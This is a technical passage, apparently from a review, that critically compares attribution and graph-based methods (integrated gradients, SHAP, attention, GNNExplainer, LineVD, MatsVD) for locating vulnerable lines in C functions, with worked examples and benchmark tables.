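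SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define an input's score as the average change in the expected output when that input becomes known, over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. The exact calculation considers every subset of the inputs, about 2 × 10¹⁵ for the 51 tokens of `set_name`, so practical versions approximate the score. DeepLiftSHAP averages DeepLift scores over many baselines (*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, 2023). GradientSHAP does roughly the same for integrated gradients, averaging gradients over randomly drawn baselines.

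Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even when both are computed exactly. One example is F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of 0 for both inputs and actual values of 1 and 3, which could represent a detector that reacts only when it sees both a copy and an unchecked length. Along the straight path from the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because the output rises only when the second input is added and each input is second in half of the orders. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. If x₁ stood for line 3 of `set_name` and x₂ for line 1, integrated gradients would rank line 3 first, while the Shapley value would rank the two lines equally.

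### From embeddings to line scores

A tokeniser turns each token into an index in the model's vocabulary. Changing an index slightly is meaningless, because indices are whole numbers and adjacent ones may represent unrelated tokens. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, therefore compute gradients at the output of the embedding layer, which replaces each index with a vector. In CodeBERT this gives 768 scores per token, which are summed to give the token's score. Captum is an open-source library of attribution methods, and its version of integrated gradients for a chosen layer is called layer integrated gradients (LIG). Both studies of LineVul use LIG.

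Choosing a baseline is harder for code than for images, where a black picture usually works. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a zero vector for every token. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so a zero vector naturally represents a word with no importance. A common alternative replaces every token of the function with the padding token used to fill short inputs, and leaves the start and end markers in place.

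Neither baseline resembles a program, and most points on the path between the padding vector and the vector for `memcpy` correspond to no token. Miglani and colleagues warn that swapping tokens for padding can produce inputs unlike any natural text, on which the model's output may be unreliable. The baseline also determines what the scores explain. With padding, they explain why the detector reacts more to `set_name` than to an empty input, but a reviewer would rather know why it reacts more to `set_name` than to a safe version of the same function. Neither Fu and Tantithamthavorn nor Al Debeyan and colleagues name the baseline they used.

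To score a line, both studies add up the scores of its tokens. Saliency's absolute values can only raise the total, but integrated gradients can also lower it. The following made-up scores for `set_name` add up to 0.89:

| Line | Positive scores | Negative scores | Signed total | Total of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 `int set_name(...) {` | 0.40 | −0.34 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| 2 `char *dst = u->name;` | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
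| 3 `memcpy(dst, src, len);` | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 4 `u->name_len = len;` | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 5 `return 0;` | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 6 `}` | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With signed totals, the `memcpy` line ranks first and the signature fourth. With absolute values, the signature ranks first again, because the scores of its 21 tokens add up without cancelling. But in signed totals, a line with strong evidence in both directions ends up near zero, next to lines that the detector barely used.

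### Attention against five gradient methods

Fu and Tantithamthavorn applied all six methods to one fine-tuned detector, so any differences come from the way each method reads the model. The *LineVul Replication Package* gives the average number of initial false alarms and the accuracies for shorter lists, and the table adds random orders for the two example functions from the previous section:

| Method | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 | Average false alarms | Recall at 1% of lines |
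|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10% | 46% | 65% | 4.56 | 24% |
| Saliency | 6% | 36% | 58% | 6.93 | 13% |
| DeepLift | 8% | 35% | 57% | 6.27 | 13% |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 8% | 35% | 57% | 6.26 | 13% |
| LIG | 9% | 36% | 53% | 8.31 | 19% |
| GradientSHAP | 8% | 34% | 52% | 7.82 | 13% |
| Random, 3 of 40 lines labelled | 8% | 34% | 59% | 9.25 | – |
| Random, 7 of 95 lines labelled | 7% | 32% | 55% | 11.00 | – |

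Attention does better than the gradient methods on every measure. Surprisingly, the gradient methods' accuracies are about what a random order achieves on the two example functions. Their median of 3 to 4 initial false alarms looks better than a random order's 8, but both this median and attention's median of 1 conflict with the accuracies for short lists. Still, the published accuracies give little reason to think that gradients locate BigVul's labelled lines.

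Among the gradient methods, LIG has the best Top-1 accuracy and the best recall at 1% of lines, but also the most false alarms on average. Negative scores may explain the high average, since they can push a labelled line to the very bottom of the ranking, where it adds dozens of false alarms.

The Top-10 results also fit the suspicion about long lines. Al Debeyan and colleagues found that saliency and DeepLift produce only positive scores on LineVul. They attribute this to the model's architecture, although saliency's absolute value would have this effect on any model. If every score is positive, each additional token raises a line's total, as with attention. Saliency, DeepLift and DeepLiftSHAP reach 57% or 58%, while LIG and GradientSHAP, whose scores can cancel, reach 52% or 53%. This gap would be expected if long lines are labelled vulnerable more often than short ones, but five methods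 on one model cannot establish that.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn conclude that future work should use attention to explain transformer detectors. But a gradient method could correctly identify the lines the detector relies on and still score badly if those lines aren't labelled as vulnerable.

### Do LineVul's correct verdicts rest on the vulnerable lines?

To investigate that possibility, Al Debeyan and colleagues retrained LineVul on BigVul with the original data split. The retrained model correctly flagged 937 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions. They ran LIG on each of the 937, summed the token scores for each line, and counted a line as contributing to the verdict if its total was positive. They then compared these lines with BigVul's labels.

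For LineVul, 62% of the labelled lines received a positive LIG score and 38% did not. The abstract and conclusion give different figures, 43% and 57%, without explanation. They also describe the result as the share of cases in which the verdict did not rest on the vulnerable lines, which the measurement does not fully support. If a function has four labelled lines and three receive a positive score, a quarter of the lines count as misses, yet the verdict may well rest on the flaw.

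A positive total is also an easy test to pass. In the made-up scores for `set_name`, five of the six lines pass it. If the signs of the scores were random, about half of all lines would pass, and the real share may be higher because the scores of a flagged function should have a positive sum. Al Debeyan and colleagues do not report what share of unlabelled lines had positive totals. If that share were also near 62%, the agreement would be no evidence that the scores locate the flaw.

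The 62% is also hard to reconcile with the 512-token limit. If only 31% of the labelled lines reach the model, as the paper's own count for BigVul implies, LIG cannot assign attribution to 62% of them. The two figures are compatible if the 62% excludes truncated lines, or if it is an average over functions, because a long function with many truncated lines would then count only once.

Al Debeyan and colleagues read the explanations by hand and identified two biases. First, LineVul seemed to react to lines that often appear near vulnerabilities, such as those for memory management and input validation, even when those lines were harmless. BigVul contains the patched version of each vulnerable function, but LineVul's training data leaves it out. A model can therefore learn that `memcpy` suggests a vulnerability without seeing the same `memcpy` line in a safe function. The researchers added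 the patched versions as safe examples, which increased the number of safe functions by 5%.

The other bias involved comments, which cannot affect what a program does. In 39% of the correctly flagged functions, LIG gave at least one comment line a positive total. This figure also needs a baseline. If the sign of each comment line's total were random, a function with one comment line would be counted half of the time, and a function with six would be counted 98% of the time. The share of functions that contain comments would help show whether 39% is high.

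They removed all comments, then dropped every vulnerable function that had become identical to its patched version. This reduced the vulnerable functions from 10,900 to 7,716, so for 29% of them the recorded fix had changed only comments. Any labelled lines in those functions were comments, and in the original data a positive score on such a comment would have counted as agreement. Other researchers routinely remove comments. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (2024), for example, uses the LineVD study's cleaning procedure, which deletes comment lines and ignores changes to whitespace.

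On the cleaned data, LineVul's F1 rose from 0.92 to 0.96 and agreement from 62% to 68%. Al Debeyan and colleagues evaluated each model ten times and found the gain in F1 statistically significant (p = 0.0019). But they made all three changes together, so their results do not show the effect of each one. They write that all models ran on the same test set, yet they report one score for the original dataset and one for the cleaned version. If the test functions changed too, dropping 29% of the vulnerable ones, many of them probably mislabelled, could have raised both F1 and agreement even if the model still relied on the same kinds of lines.

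They also examined the 118 vulnerable functions that LineVul missed. For these functions, a positive score marks a line that contributed to the "safe" verdict. They found that the token limit was the main cause of the misses, so they tried LongCoder, which accepts longer inputs. They could also have found this problem without attributions, by counting the tokens in each function.

### Two readings of a mismatch

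If LIG ranks line 4 of `set_name` first and gives the `memcpy` line a negative total, either the attribution is wrong and the model did use the `memcpy` line, or the attribution is right and the model used the wrong line. Al Debeyan and colleagues take the second view and attribute the mismatch to the training data, but cleaning the data will not fix a wrong attribution.

Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem when they introduced integrated gradients. They could not think of an empirical test that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or from the side effects of altering the input, so they started from axioms. The axioms rule out some errors, such as a score of 0 for the only input that matters, but the min example shows that they still allow different rankings.

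A mismatch can also come from the labels. Al Debeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the lines changed by a fix may not be the root cause. Even with perfect labels, other lines may be useful for the model's prediction. In an image from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients highlights both a butterfly and the leaf it sits on. Line 1 of `set_name` similarly provides context, because it shows that `len` comes from the caller.

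Other models show similar mismatches. Pintore and colleagues find little overlap between integrated gradients attributions and BigVul's labels across nine detectors, and they too suspect spurious correlations. A thesis, *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Detection*, applies LIG to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a general code model prompted with a few solved examples. Fewer than 2% of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were vulnerable, even when the verdict was correct, and 40% to 52% came from the examples.

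The thesis presents the 2% as a striking gap, but it may be close to chance. If a prompt contained three example functions and one function to judge, each 500 tokens long, and 7% of the last function's tokens were vulnerable, then 35 of the 2,000 tokens, or 1.75%, would be vulnerable. The examples would make up 75% of this prompt, so a share of 40% to 52% would mean that LIG favoured the rest of the prompt.

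One could test whether a detector used the tokens with positive scores by changing the function and running the same detector on it again. Comments are the cleanest case because removing them leaves the program's behaviour unchanged and the result is still ordinary code. If the detector's output for a function stays at 0.93 without its comments, the positive scores on the comments were probably wrong. If the output falls sharply, the model did use them. Al Debeyan and colleagues removed the comments and then retrained, so their experiment doesn't show whether the original model used them.

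For the vulnerable line, the test needs two changes. One deletes the line that the attribution ranked first, here line 4, and the other applies the real fix. Starting from an output of 0.93, there are four possible outcomes, shown here with invented numbers:

| Output without line 4 | Output with the fix | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.20 | The model uses the flaw, and the attribution is wrong |
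| 0.25 | 0.91 | The model uses the wrong line, and the attribution is right |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | The model uses both, and the attribution misses the flaw |
| 0.91 | 0.91 | The model uses something else, or several parts that are each enough |

The test needs controls. A detector might lower its output for any function with an additional `if`, so one control should insert a check that does not limit `len`. Another should delete a random line of similar length, to show how much the output changes from deletion alone. In the last case in the table, deleting several lines together could show whether they duplicate each other's effect.

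One can also test the attribution method separately, using an input whose correct score is known in advance. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) does this for FeatureSHAP, a method based on Shapley values, by adding an irrelevant feature to the input of four language models that write or summarise code. FeatureSHAP gave that feature a median score of 0 on every model. This shows that the method rarely credits noise, but not that it finds the features a model uses. For a detector, one could add a particular comment to every vulnerable training function and no safe one, then confirm that the trained model's output depends on that comment. A reliable attribution method would then rank the comment first.

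## IVDetect and LineVD: explaining a graph detector and training one on statements

Attention and gradient methods score LineVul's input tokens, and summing those scores over each line favours long lines. IVDetect and LineVD do not need this sum because they run on the program dependence graph (PDG), whose nodes are statements. IVDetect classifies a whole function, then searches for the part of its PDG that is enough to produce the same prediction. LineVD is trained on labelled statements and predicts the vulnerable ones directly.

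### IVDetect's detector

Li and colleagues first turn each statement into a vector that combines the fragments of the names in the statement, its syntax tree, its variables and their types, and the statements it depends on. They represent words with GloVe vectors, an older kind of embedding that gives each word the same vector wherever it appears. Small recurrent and attention layers then merge all of this information.

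A graph convolutional network (GCN) then updates each statement's vector using a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors in the PDG. The graph's structure determines these weights, whereas a graph attention network (GAT) learns them. A pooling layer combines the updated vectors into one fixed-size vector for the function, from which a classifier computes the probability that the function is vulnerable.

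Control and data dependences help the detector. Li and colleagues added the features one at a time on BigVul and measured the AUC, the chance that a random vulnerable function gets a higher score than a random safe one. The AUC was 0.75 with plain tokens and 0.83 after they added name fragments, syntax and variables. Adding control dependences raised it to 0.85, and adding data dependences raised it to 0.90.

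### A mask over the edges

To explain a verdict, Li and colleagues use GNNExplainer, a method for any graph neural network that Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) introduced in *GNNExplainer*. It looks for a small subgraph G_S that tells us as much as possible about the prediction Y:

```
maximise  MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)
```

MI is mutual information, and H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. H(Y) is constant because the detector is fixed, so the task is to find the subgraph that gives the least uncertain prediction. But entropy would also be low for a subgraph that led the detector to predict the opposite class with high confidence. To explain why the model predicted a particular class, Ying and colleagues therefore minimise the cross-entropy for that class instead.

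Trying every subgraph is impossible, since a PDG with 100 edges has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of edges. GNNExplainer gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers by gradient descent:

```
minimise over M:  −log P(Y = y | A ⊙ sigmoid(M))  +  penalties
```

A is the matrix of the function's edges, M holds one adjustable number per edge, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The sigmoid function squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The procedure has five steps:

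1. Run the detector on the whole PDG and record its verdict y.
2. Give every edge a starting value in M.
3. Run the detector on the graph with its edges scaled by sigmoid(M), and compute the loss. One penalty grows with the size of the mask, and another pushes its values towards 0 or 1.
4. Change M to reduce the loss, leave the detector's own weights alone, and repeat from step 3.
5. Drop the edges with low values. The remaining edges and the statements they join are the explanation.

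The vulnerable version of `set_name` has four data dependences: line 1 passes `u` to line 2, `src` and `len` to line 3, and `u` and `len` to line 4, and line 2 passes `dst` to line 3. With invented outputs and a size penalty of 0.05 per edge, the loss for four of the possible masks would be:

| Edges kept | Output | −log(output) | Size penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
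| 1→3 and 2→3 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 1→3 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| None | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

The second mask scores better, so the explanation is lines 1, 2 and 3. A larger size penalty would favour fewer edges, so the length of the explanation depends partly on how the penalty is set. `return 0;` has no data dependence, so it can never appear in an explanation, even if its text affected the prediction.

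The last row of the table shows a related weakness. The detector still processes the `memcpy` line after every edge is removed, so the mask measures the contribution of edges directly and that of statements only indirectly. In IVDetect, the statement vectors already include information about their neighbours before the GCN runs. If those vectors stay fixed while the mask changes, removing an edge leaves some of its influence in place.

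Li and colleagues describe an edge as important if removing it changes the verdict, whereas GNNExplainer's objective favors a subgraph that is enough for the verdict. These criteria give different results when either of two edges is enough on its own. As with deleting tokens, removing just one of them changes nothing, so neither would count as important. GNNExplainer would keep one of the two, and which one it keeps could depend on the starting values.

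Li and colleagues illustrate the result with a Linux driver for Chrome OS devices. The driver copies a structure from user memory at line 6 to learn its size, then copies it again at line 13, and another thread can change the size in between. Their explanation covers lines 13–15, 22–23 and 25–27. It counts as correct because it contains the second copy and both lines they regard as vulnerable (23 and 27). But it leaves out line 6, and without that line a reviewer cannot see that the driver copies the structure twice.

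### GNNExplainer against attention and gradients

Only BigVul had line labels, so Li and colleagues trained the detector on two other datasets, Reveal and FFmpeg+QEMU, and ran it on BigVul. They kept the vulnerable functions that it flagged and compared three ways of choosing statements. GNNExplainer was one. The second took edge weights from a GAT, and the third used the gradient of the loss with respect to each edge. The table gives the share of functions whose subgraph contained at least one correct statement:

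| Statements in the subgraph | GAT attention | Gradients | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 16% | 19% | 30% |
| 3 | 41% | 43% | 54% |
| 5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 67% | 73% |
| Mean first rank | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

GNNExplainer is the most accurate at every size, by 11 points at two and three statements and by 6 to 8 points at ten. The "400%" improvement in the abstract is the rise from 1% to 5% in the first row. All three methods may do so poorly in that row because they score edges, and an edge selects at least two statements. Accuracy grows slowly beyond five statements, so Li and colleagues chose five as the default.

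They attribute the weak result of attention to the fact that several paths can connect two statements. The weight of an edge is then an average over those paths, while GNNExplainer scores a subgraph as a whole. Ying and colleagues, who used the same two baselines, average the weights because in a graph with cycles a direct neighbour can also be a neighbour two steps away, so it is unclear which layer's weight to use. The problem with gradients is that they describe tiny changes, while an edge either exists or does not, and removing it can have quite a different effect.

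Ying and colleagues also object that attention weights are the same for every node whose label the network predicts. This matters when one graph contains many predictions, but IVDetect makes only one per function. A more relevant problem is that IVDetect's detector is a GCN, which has no edge attention, so the attention baseline needs a separate GAT. The attention and GNNExplainer columns therefore report explanations of different models, and some of the gap between them could come from the detectors.

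Li and colleagues split the flagged functions into training, tuning and test sets, and write that the fixed statements served as labels for training the interpretation model, but GNNExplainer's loss has no term for line labels. Perhaps they used the labels only to choose settings such as the size penalty, in which case IVDetect still benefited slightly from them.

The search is also slow because GNNExplainer optimises a new mask for every function. Explaining all 179,299 functions in their version of BigVul took about nine days, or roughly four seconds each. Hin and Chen found that a single explanation could take over a minute, depending on the configuration.

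### LineVD: a label for every statement

Hin and Chen objected that an explanation method cannot learn from statement labels even when a dataset has them. Their LineVD locates vulnerable statements by classifying the nodes of the PDG, in four steps.

CodeBERT encodes the whole function and each statement separately, producing one vector for each. A two-layer GAT then passes information between the statement vectors along the PDG's data and control dependences. A shared set of linear layers classifies the function vector and every updated statement vector. LineVD multiplies each statement's output by the function's predicted class, which is 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe. Every statement in a function predicted safe is therefore also marked safe, because a safe function cannot contain a vulnerable line.

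Each GAT layer computes a new vector h′ᵢ for statement i from its old vector hᵢ and those of its neighbours:

```
z_i  = W h_i
e_ij = LeakyReLU(a · [z_i ‖ z_j])
α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)
h'_i = act(Σ_j α_ij z_j)
```

W is a learned matrix and a is a learned vector. ‖ denotes joining two vectors end to end, LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero, and act is another non-linear function. The sums run over the neighbours of i, and LineVD adds a self-loop so that each statement is also its own neighbour.

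Take lines 1, 2 and 3 of `set_name` as the graph, with edges from each line to the lines that depend on it. Line 3 then has three neighbours: line 1, line 2 and itself. Suppose that z₁ = (1, 0), z₂ = (0, 1), z₃ = (1, 1) and a = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first half of a multiplies z₃, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for every neighbour. The second half multiplies the neighbour's own vector:

| Neighbour | From line 3 | From the neighbour | e | exp(e) | α |
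|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1, the signature | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.55 |
| Line 2, defines `dst` | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.12 |
| Line 3, `memcpy` | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.33 |

The new vector for line 3 is 0.55 · (1, 0) + 0.12 · (0, 1) + 0.33 · (1, 1), or about (0.88, 0.45). If act is a ReLU, it leaves this vector unchanged. The vector now includes some information about where `len` comes from, which the text of the `memcpy` line does not show. A second layer would repeat the calculation with the updated vectors, adding information from statements two steps away.

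The signature (line 1) has the largest weight here, 0.55, but this does not mark it as vulnerable. The weight only sets how much line 1 contributes to the vector for line 3, which the classifier then scores. LineVul ranks lines using attention weights, whereas LineVD uses them to build statement vectors and ranks statements by the output of a classifier trained on line labels.

Those labels follow the dependence rule from the first section. Hin and Chen trained on roughly equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions but kept the natural imbalance in the test set. They chose the probability threshold that gave the best F1 on the validation data.

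### LineVD against IVDetect

Hin and Chen re-implemented IVDetect and tested both systems on BigVul:

| | IVDetect | LineVD |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within five statements | 0.695 | 0.900 |
| Mean first rank | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Recall on statements | 0.140 | 0.533 |
| AUC on statements | 0.463 | 0.913 |

LineVD's statement F1 is 0.360, with a precision of 0.271. Hin and Chen report a 104% improvement over IVDetect, which implies an F1 of about 0.18 for IVDetect. IVDetect's AUC is slightly below 0.5, the score of a random order. Its accuracy within five statements matches the 67% that Li and colleagues reported, but its mean first rank is much worse than their 3.5. This is probably because Li and colleagues left out statements the explanation had not selected.

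LineVD ranks a labelled statement first in 575 functions and second in 67. The highest-ranked labelled statement is in the top five in 89% of functions, but a few very poor rankings raise its mean rank to 3.8.

Hin and Chen also list correct and incorrect predictions for each type of statement, and adding these up helps explain LineVD's F1 of 0.360. The test set has about 314,000 statements, of which 7,215 (2.3%) are labelled vulnerable. LineVD flags 14,176 statements, 3,873 of them correctly. A reviewer who read everything it flagged would read 4.5% of the statements and find 54% of those labelled vulnerable, with nearly three false alarms for each one found.

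The same counts raise a concern about the labels. Function declarations appear 18,592 times, about once per function in the test set, and 656 of them are labelled vulnerable. If the two sets of results describe the same test run, a trivial method that always ranked the signature first would put a labelled line at the top in 656 functions, compared with 575 for LineVD. Signatures are probably labelled so often because inserted checks tend to test a parameter, and the labelling rule also marks lines that a check depends on. LineVD classifies function declarations better than any other statement type, with an F1 of 0.68. Hin and Chen suggest that this is because a declaration contains more information than other statements, but LineVD may have learned only that the signature of a vulnerable function usually has a label.

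A random ranking would also do well under this rule. Weng, Qin and colleagues applied the same rule for their later system, *MatsVD*, and were left with 7,977 vulnerable functions, so a tenth of the data would have about 800. The 7,215 labels would then average about nine per function. Five random lines would include at least one of nine labelled lines 40% of the time in a 95-line function and 74% in a 40-line function. IVDetect's 67% to 70% falls between these values, so it may be no better than chance. LineVD's 90% is above both, but it still has to be compared with the signature baseline.

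The comparison is also uneven because LineVD can learn from its training labels which kinds of statements the labelling rule tends to mark. In the original experiment, IVDetect's detector learned only from function labels in other datasets, and its explanation can point to a labelled signature only if the detector relied on that signature.

### The verdict does more than the graph

Hin and Chen trained variants of LineVD with and without the graph layers, and with and without the function verdict. These are the F1 scores on statements:

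| Graph layers | Without the verdict | With the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.129 | 0.296 |
| GCN, control dependences only | 0.084 | 0.283 |
| GCN, full PDG | 0.085 | 0.310 |
| GAT, control dependences only | 0.115 | 0.304 |
| GAT, full PDG | 0.150 | 0.360 |

The graph alone gives 0.150, the verdict alone 0.296, and both together 0.360. Most of the gain therefore comes from knowing whether the function is vulnerable. Without the verdict, only the GAT with the full PDG improves on the plain model, and the other three graph variants do worse. The graph helps more with the verdict, adding 0.064.

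The verdict matters so much because nearly all statements belong to safe functions, where any flag is a false alarm. Half of the training functions were vulnerable, compared with about one in twenty in the test set, so a statement classifier by itself would tend to flag too much. Multiplying by the verdict removes all false alarms in functions that the model considers safe.

Recall also rises, from 0.254 to 0.533 for the GAT on the full PDG, even though multiplication can only switch statements off. Hin and Chen do not explain this. One likely reason is that, with fewer false alarms from safe functions, the best F1 may come at a lower threshold, which flags more of the statements labelled vulnerable. Training on function labels could also improve the shared layers.

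The value of 0.129 is uncertain. In a separate comparison of embeddings, Hin and Chen report five scores for GloVe that are identical to those for the model without a graph, and five scores for CodeBERT that are identical to those for the GAT on the PDG. At least one of the two tables must contain a mistake. If 0.129 belongs to GloVe, the small gain credited to the graph alone may come from CodeBERT.

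### Unseen projects and short statements

A random split can put functions from one project in both the training and the test data, and the model may recognise a project's naming habits. Hin and Chen therefore held out each of the ten projects with the most vulnerable functions in turn and trained on the others. F1 ranged from 0.250 on QEMU to 0.333 on ImageMagick, compared with 0.360 on the random split. It was 0.301 on Linux and 0.298 on Chromium, although leaving out Chromium removes 30% of the vulnerable functions from the training data.

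Hin and Chen take this fairly small drop as evidence that LineVD generalises. The drop would also be small if LineVD relied on a pattern found in every project, such as function signatures often being labelled vulnerable. Cross-project testing cannot detect such a shortcut, because every project is labelled by the same rule.

Results vary much more between types of statement:

| Statement type | Labelled statements found | False alarms | F1 |
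|---|---|---|---|
| Function declaration | 530 of 656 | 364 | 0.68 |
| Call to a standard C function | 142 of 214 | 246 | 0.47 |
| Call to any other function | 644 of 1,226 | 2,212 | 0.32 |
| Cast | 25 of 53 | 115 | 0.26 |
| `continue` | 2 of 3 | 13 | 0.22 |
| `break` | 5 of 48 | 42 | 0.11 |
| `goto` | 3 of 51 | 15 | 0.09 |

Line 3 of `set_name` calls `memcpy`, a standard function, and LineVD handles such calls comparatively well. The same few standard functions appear in many projects, so the training data contains many examples of each. For a call to a project's own function, the model has only the name and the arguments.

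LineVD performs worst on `goto`, `break` and `continue` statements, finding 5 of the 48 vulnerable ones. `continue` has only three labelled examples. Every `break` looks the same, so a model can only tell whether one is vulnerable from the surrounding code, and the graph layers should supply that context. Hin and Chen conclude that neither a GCN nor a GAT is good enough for these statements.

### Why more layers did not help

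One GAT layer carries information one step along the PDG, so a statement can affect another three steps away only after three layers. But the number of statements within reach can grow exponentially with the number of layers. If every statement had four new neighbours, three layers would have to fit information from up to 84 other statements into one fixed-length vector. Hin et al. call this over-squashing, and found no significant improvement beyond two layers.

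Weng and colleagues attribute the problem to a different effect, over-smoothing. Every layer averages neighbouring vectors, so after many layers the vectors of nearby statements become too similar to tell apart. Their evidence for this in LineVD is a single function from the Linux kernel with four labelled lines. LineVD finds two of them and misses the other two, which have dependences on the first two. Over-smoothing, over-squashing or a threshold set slightly too high would explain these misses equally well, and LineVD has only two layers in which smoothing could occur.

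### The same order for every statement

GAT also has a limit that more layers do not remove. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that a GAT head ranks the nodes of a graph in one fixed order, whichever node is doing the attending. The proof splits the vector a into two halves, a₁ and a₂:

```
e_ij = LeakyReLU(a₁ · z_i + a₂ · z_j)
```

Only the second term depends on the neighbour j. LeakyReLU and the exponential function both preserve order, so the neighbour with the largest a₂ · z_j always gets the largest weight.

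In the worked example, the second terms are 1.0 for line 1, 0.5 for line 3 and −0.5 for line 2, so any statement with all three as neighbours would weight them in that order. Line 3's own term, the 1 in the second column of the table, doesn't affect the weights here because it adds the same amount to every score and the normalisation cancels it. When some of the sums are negative, the attending statement can change how sharply the weights differ, but not their order.

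As an example of the possible harm, suppose a copy and a log message in a function both depend on two earlier lines, a length check and a buffer definition. The check may matter most for the copy and the definition for the log message. A single GAT head must rank the two lines in the same order for both. Different heads can use different orders, but each head's order is still the same for both statements.

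Brody and colleagues move the vector a outside the LeakyReLU:

```
GAT:    e_ij = LeakyReLU(a · [W h_i ‖ W h_j])
GATv2:  e_ij = a · LeakyReLU(W [h_i ‖ h_j])
```

GATv2 applies the non-linear step after W has mixed the two vectors, so the ranking of the neighbours can depend on i. In a lookup problem built to test this difference, each query node has a letter and must find the number attached to the same letter among a set of key nodes. Every query needs a different key. A GAT with one head could not fit the training data. With eight heads it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs, while GATv2 solved the problem perfectly with one head.

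On real programs the gain is much smaller. In VarMisuse, a task about choosing the right variable for a place in a program, GATv2 reached 82.8% on unseen projects, GAT 81.2% and a plain GCN 81.4%, with standard deviations from 0.9 to 2.3 points. Brody and colleagues suggest that GAT is sufficient when the same nodes are important to every node, and that GATv2 may help most when nodes have many neighbours. PDG statements tend to have few. In Li and colleagues' kernel example, the vulnerable line 27 has four. Hin and Chen compared GAT only with GCN, so we don't know whether GATv2 would improve LineVD, though a large gain seems unlikely.

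### MatsVD: a transformer that follows the dependences

Weng and colleagues keep the PDG but replace the graph network with a transformer. A CodeT5 encoder, from the same family of models as the one in LocVul, first turns each line into a vector. Four transformer layers then let the lines exchange information, with a mask that blocks every pair of lines without a dependence:

```
a_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + m_ij
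m_ij = 0 if lines i and j share an edge or i = j, otherwise −∞
```

MatsVD uses the same attention formula that LineVul uses for tokens, but with a query q and a key k for each line. A score of −∞ becomes a weight of 0, so line 3 of `set_name` could take information from lines 1 and 2 but not from line 5. The mask treats data and control dependences alike and lets information flow in both directions. Another transformer layer combines the line vectors into one vector for the function. Like LineVD, MatsVD marks every line safe if it classifies the function as safe.

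This design addresses both of LineVD's limits. It multiplies the query and key, so the ranking of the neighbours can differ from line to line, although Brody and colleagues prove that such attention is still strictly weaker than GATv2. Each transformer layer also adds a line's previous vector back to the result, which should slow over-smoothing. However, MatsVD reads at most 155 lines and 20 tokens per line. By the earlier count, the signature of `set_name` has 21 tokens and would lose its last one.

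Weng and colleagues trained and tested the earlier systems on their version of BigVul. VELVET, the best of them, averages the scores of a transformer and a graph network.

| System | Statement F1 | Top-1 | Top-5 | Mean first rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVDetect | 38.2% | 46.7% | 63.0% | 8.7 |
| LineVD | 45.7% | 60.5% | 80.7% | 4.6 |
| LineVul | 53.8% | 24.5% | 60.6% | 9.3 |
| VELVET | 70.0% | 86.1% | 93.9% | 3.7 |
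| MatsVD without the mask | 80.6% | 90.5% | 92.2% | 3.2 |
| MatsVD | 86.0% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 2.5 |

MatsVD's F1 is 40 points above LineVD's, but the dependence mask accounts for only 5.5 of those points. Without the mask, a transformer that lets every line attend to every other line reaches 80.6%. The mask helps more in long functions, adding 11.8 points for those between 120 and 155 lines. Replacing CodeT5 with CodeBERT lowers F1 by 5 points, and averaging the token vectors of a line instead of running the full encoder lowers it by 11. How each line is encoded therefore seems to matter at least as much as the graph.

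Better function-level classification explains little of MatsVD's lead over LineVD. When Weng and colleagues tested both systems on only vulnerable functions, MatsVD had an F1 of 87.3% and LineVD had 50.9%.

### The same systems with different scores

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection*, also retested LineVD on BigVul, and the result was far lower. The table collects the figures for IVDetect and LineVD from each study:

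| System | Tested by | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVDetect | Li and colleagues | 5% | 67% |
| IVDetect | Hin and Chen | – | 69.5% |
| IVDetect | Weng and colleagues | 46.7% | 63.0% |
| LineVD | Hin and Chen | – | 90.0% |
| LineVD | Weng and colleagues | 60.5% | 80.7% |
| LineVD | Chen and colleagues | – | 23.5% |

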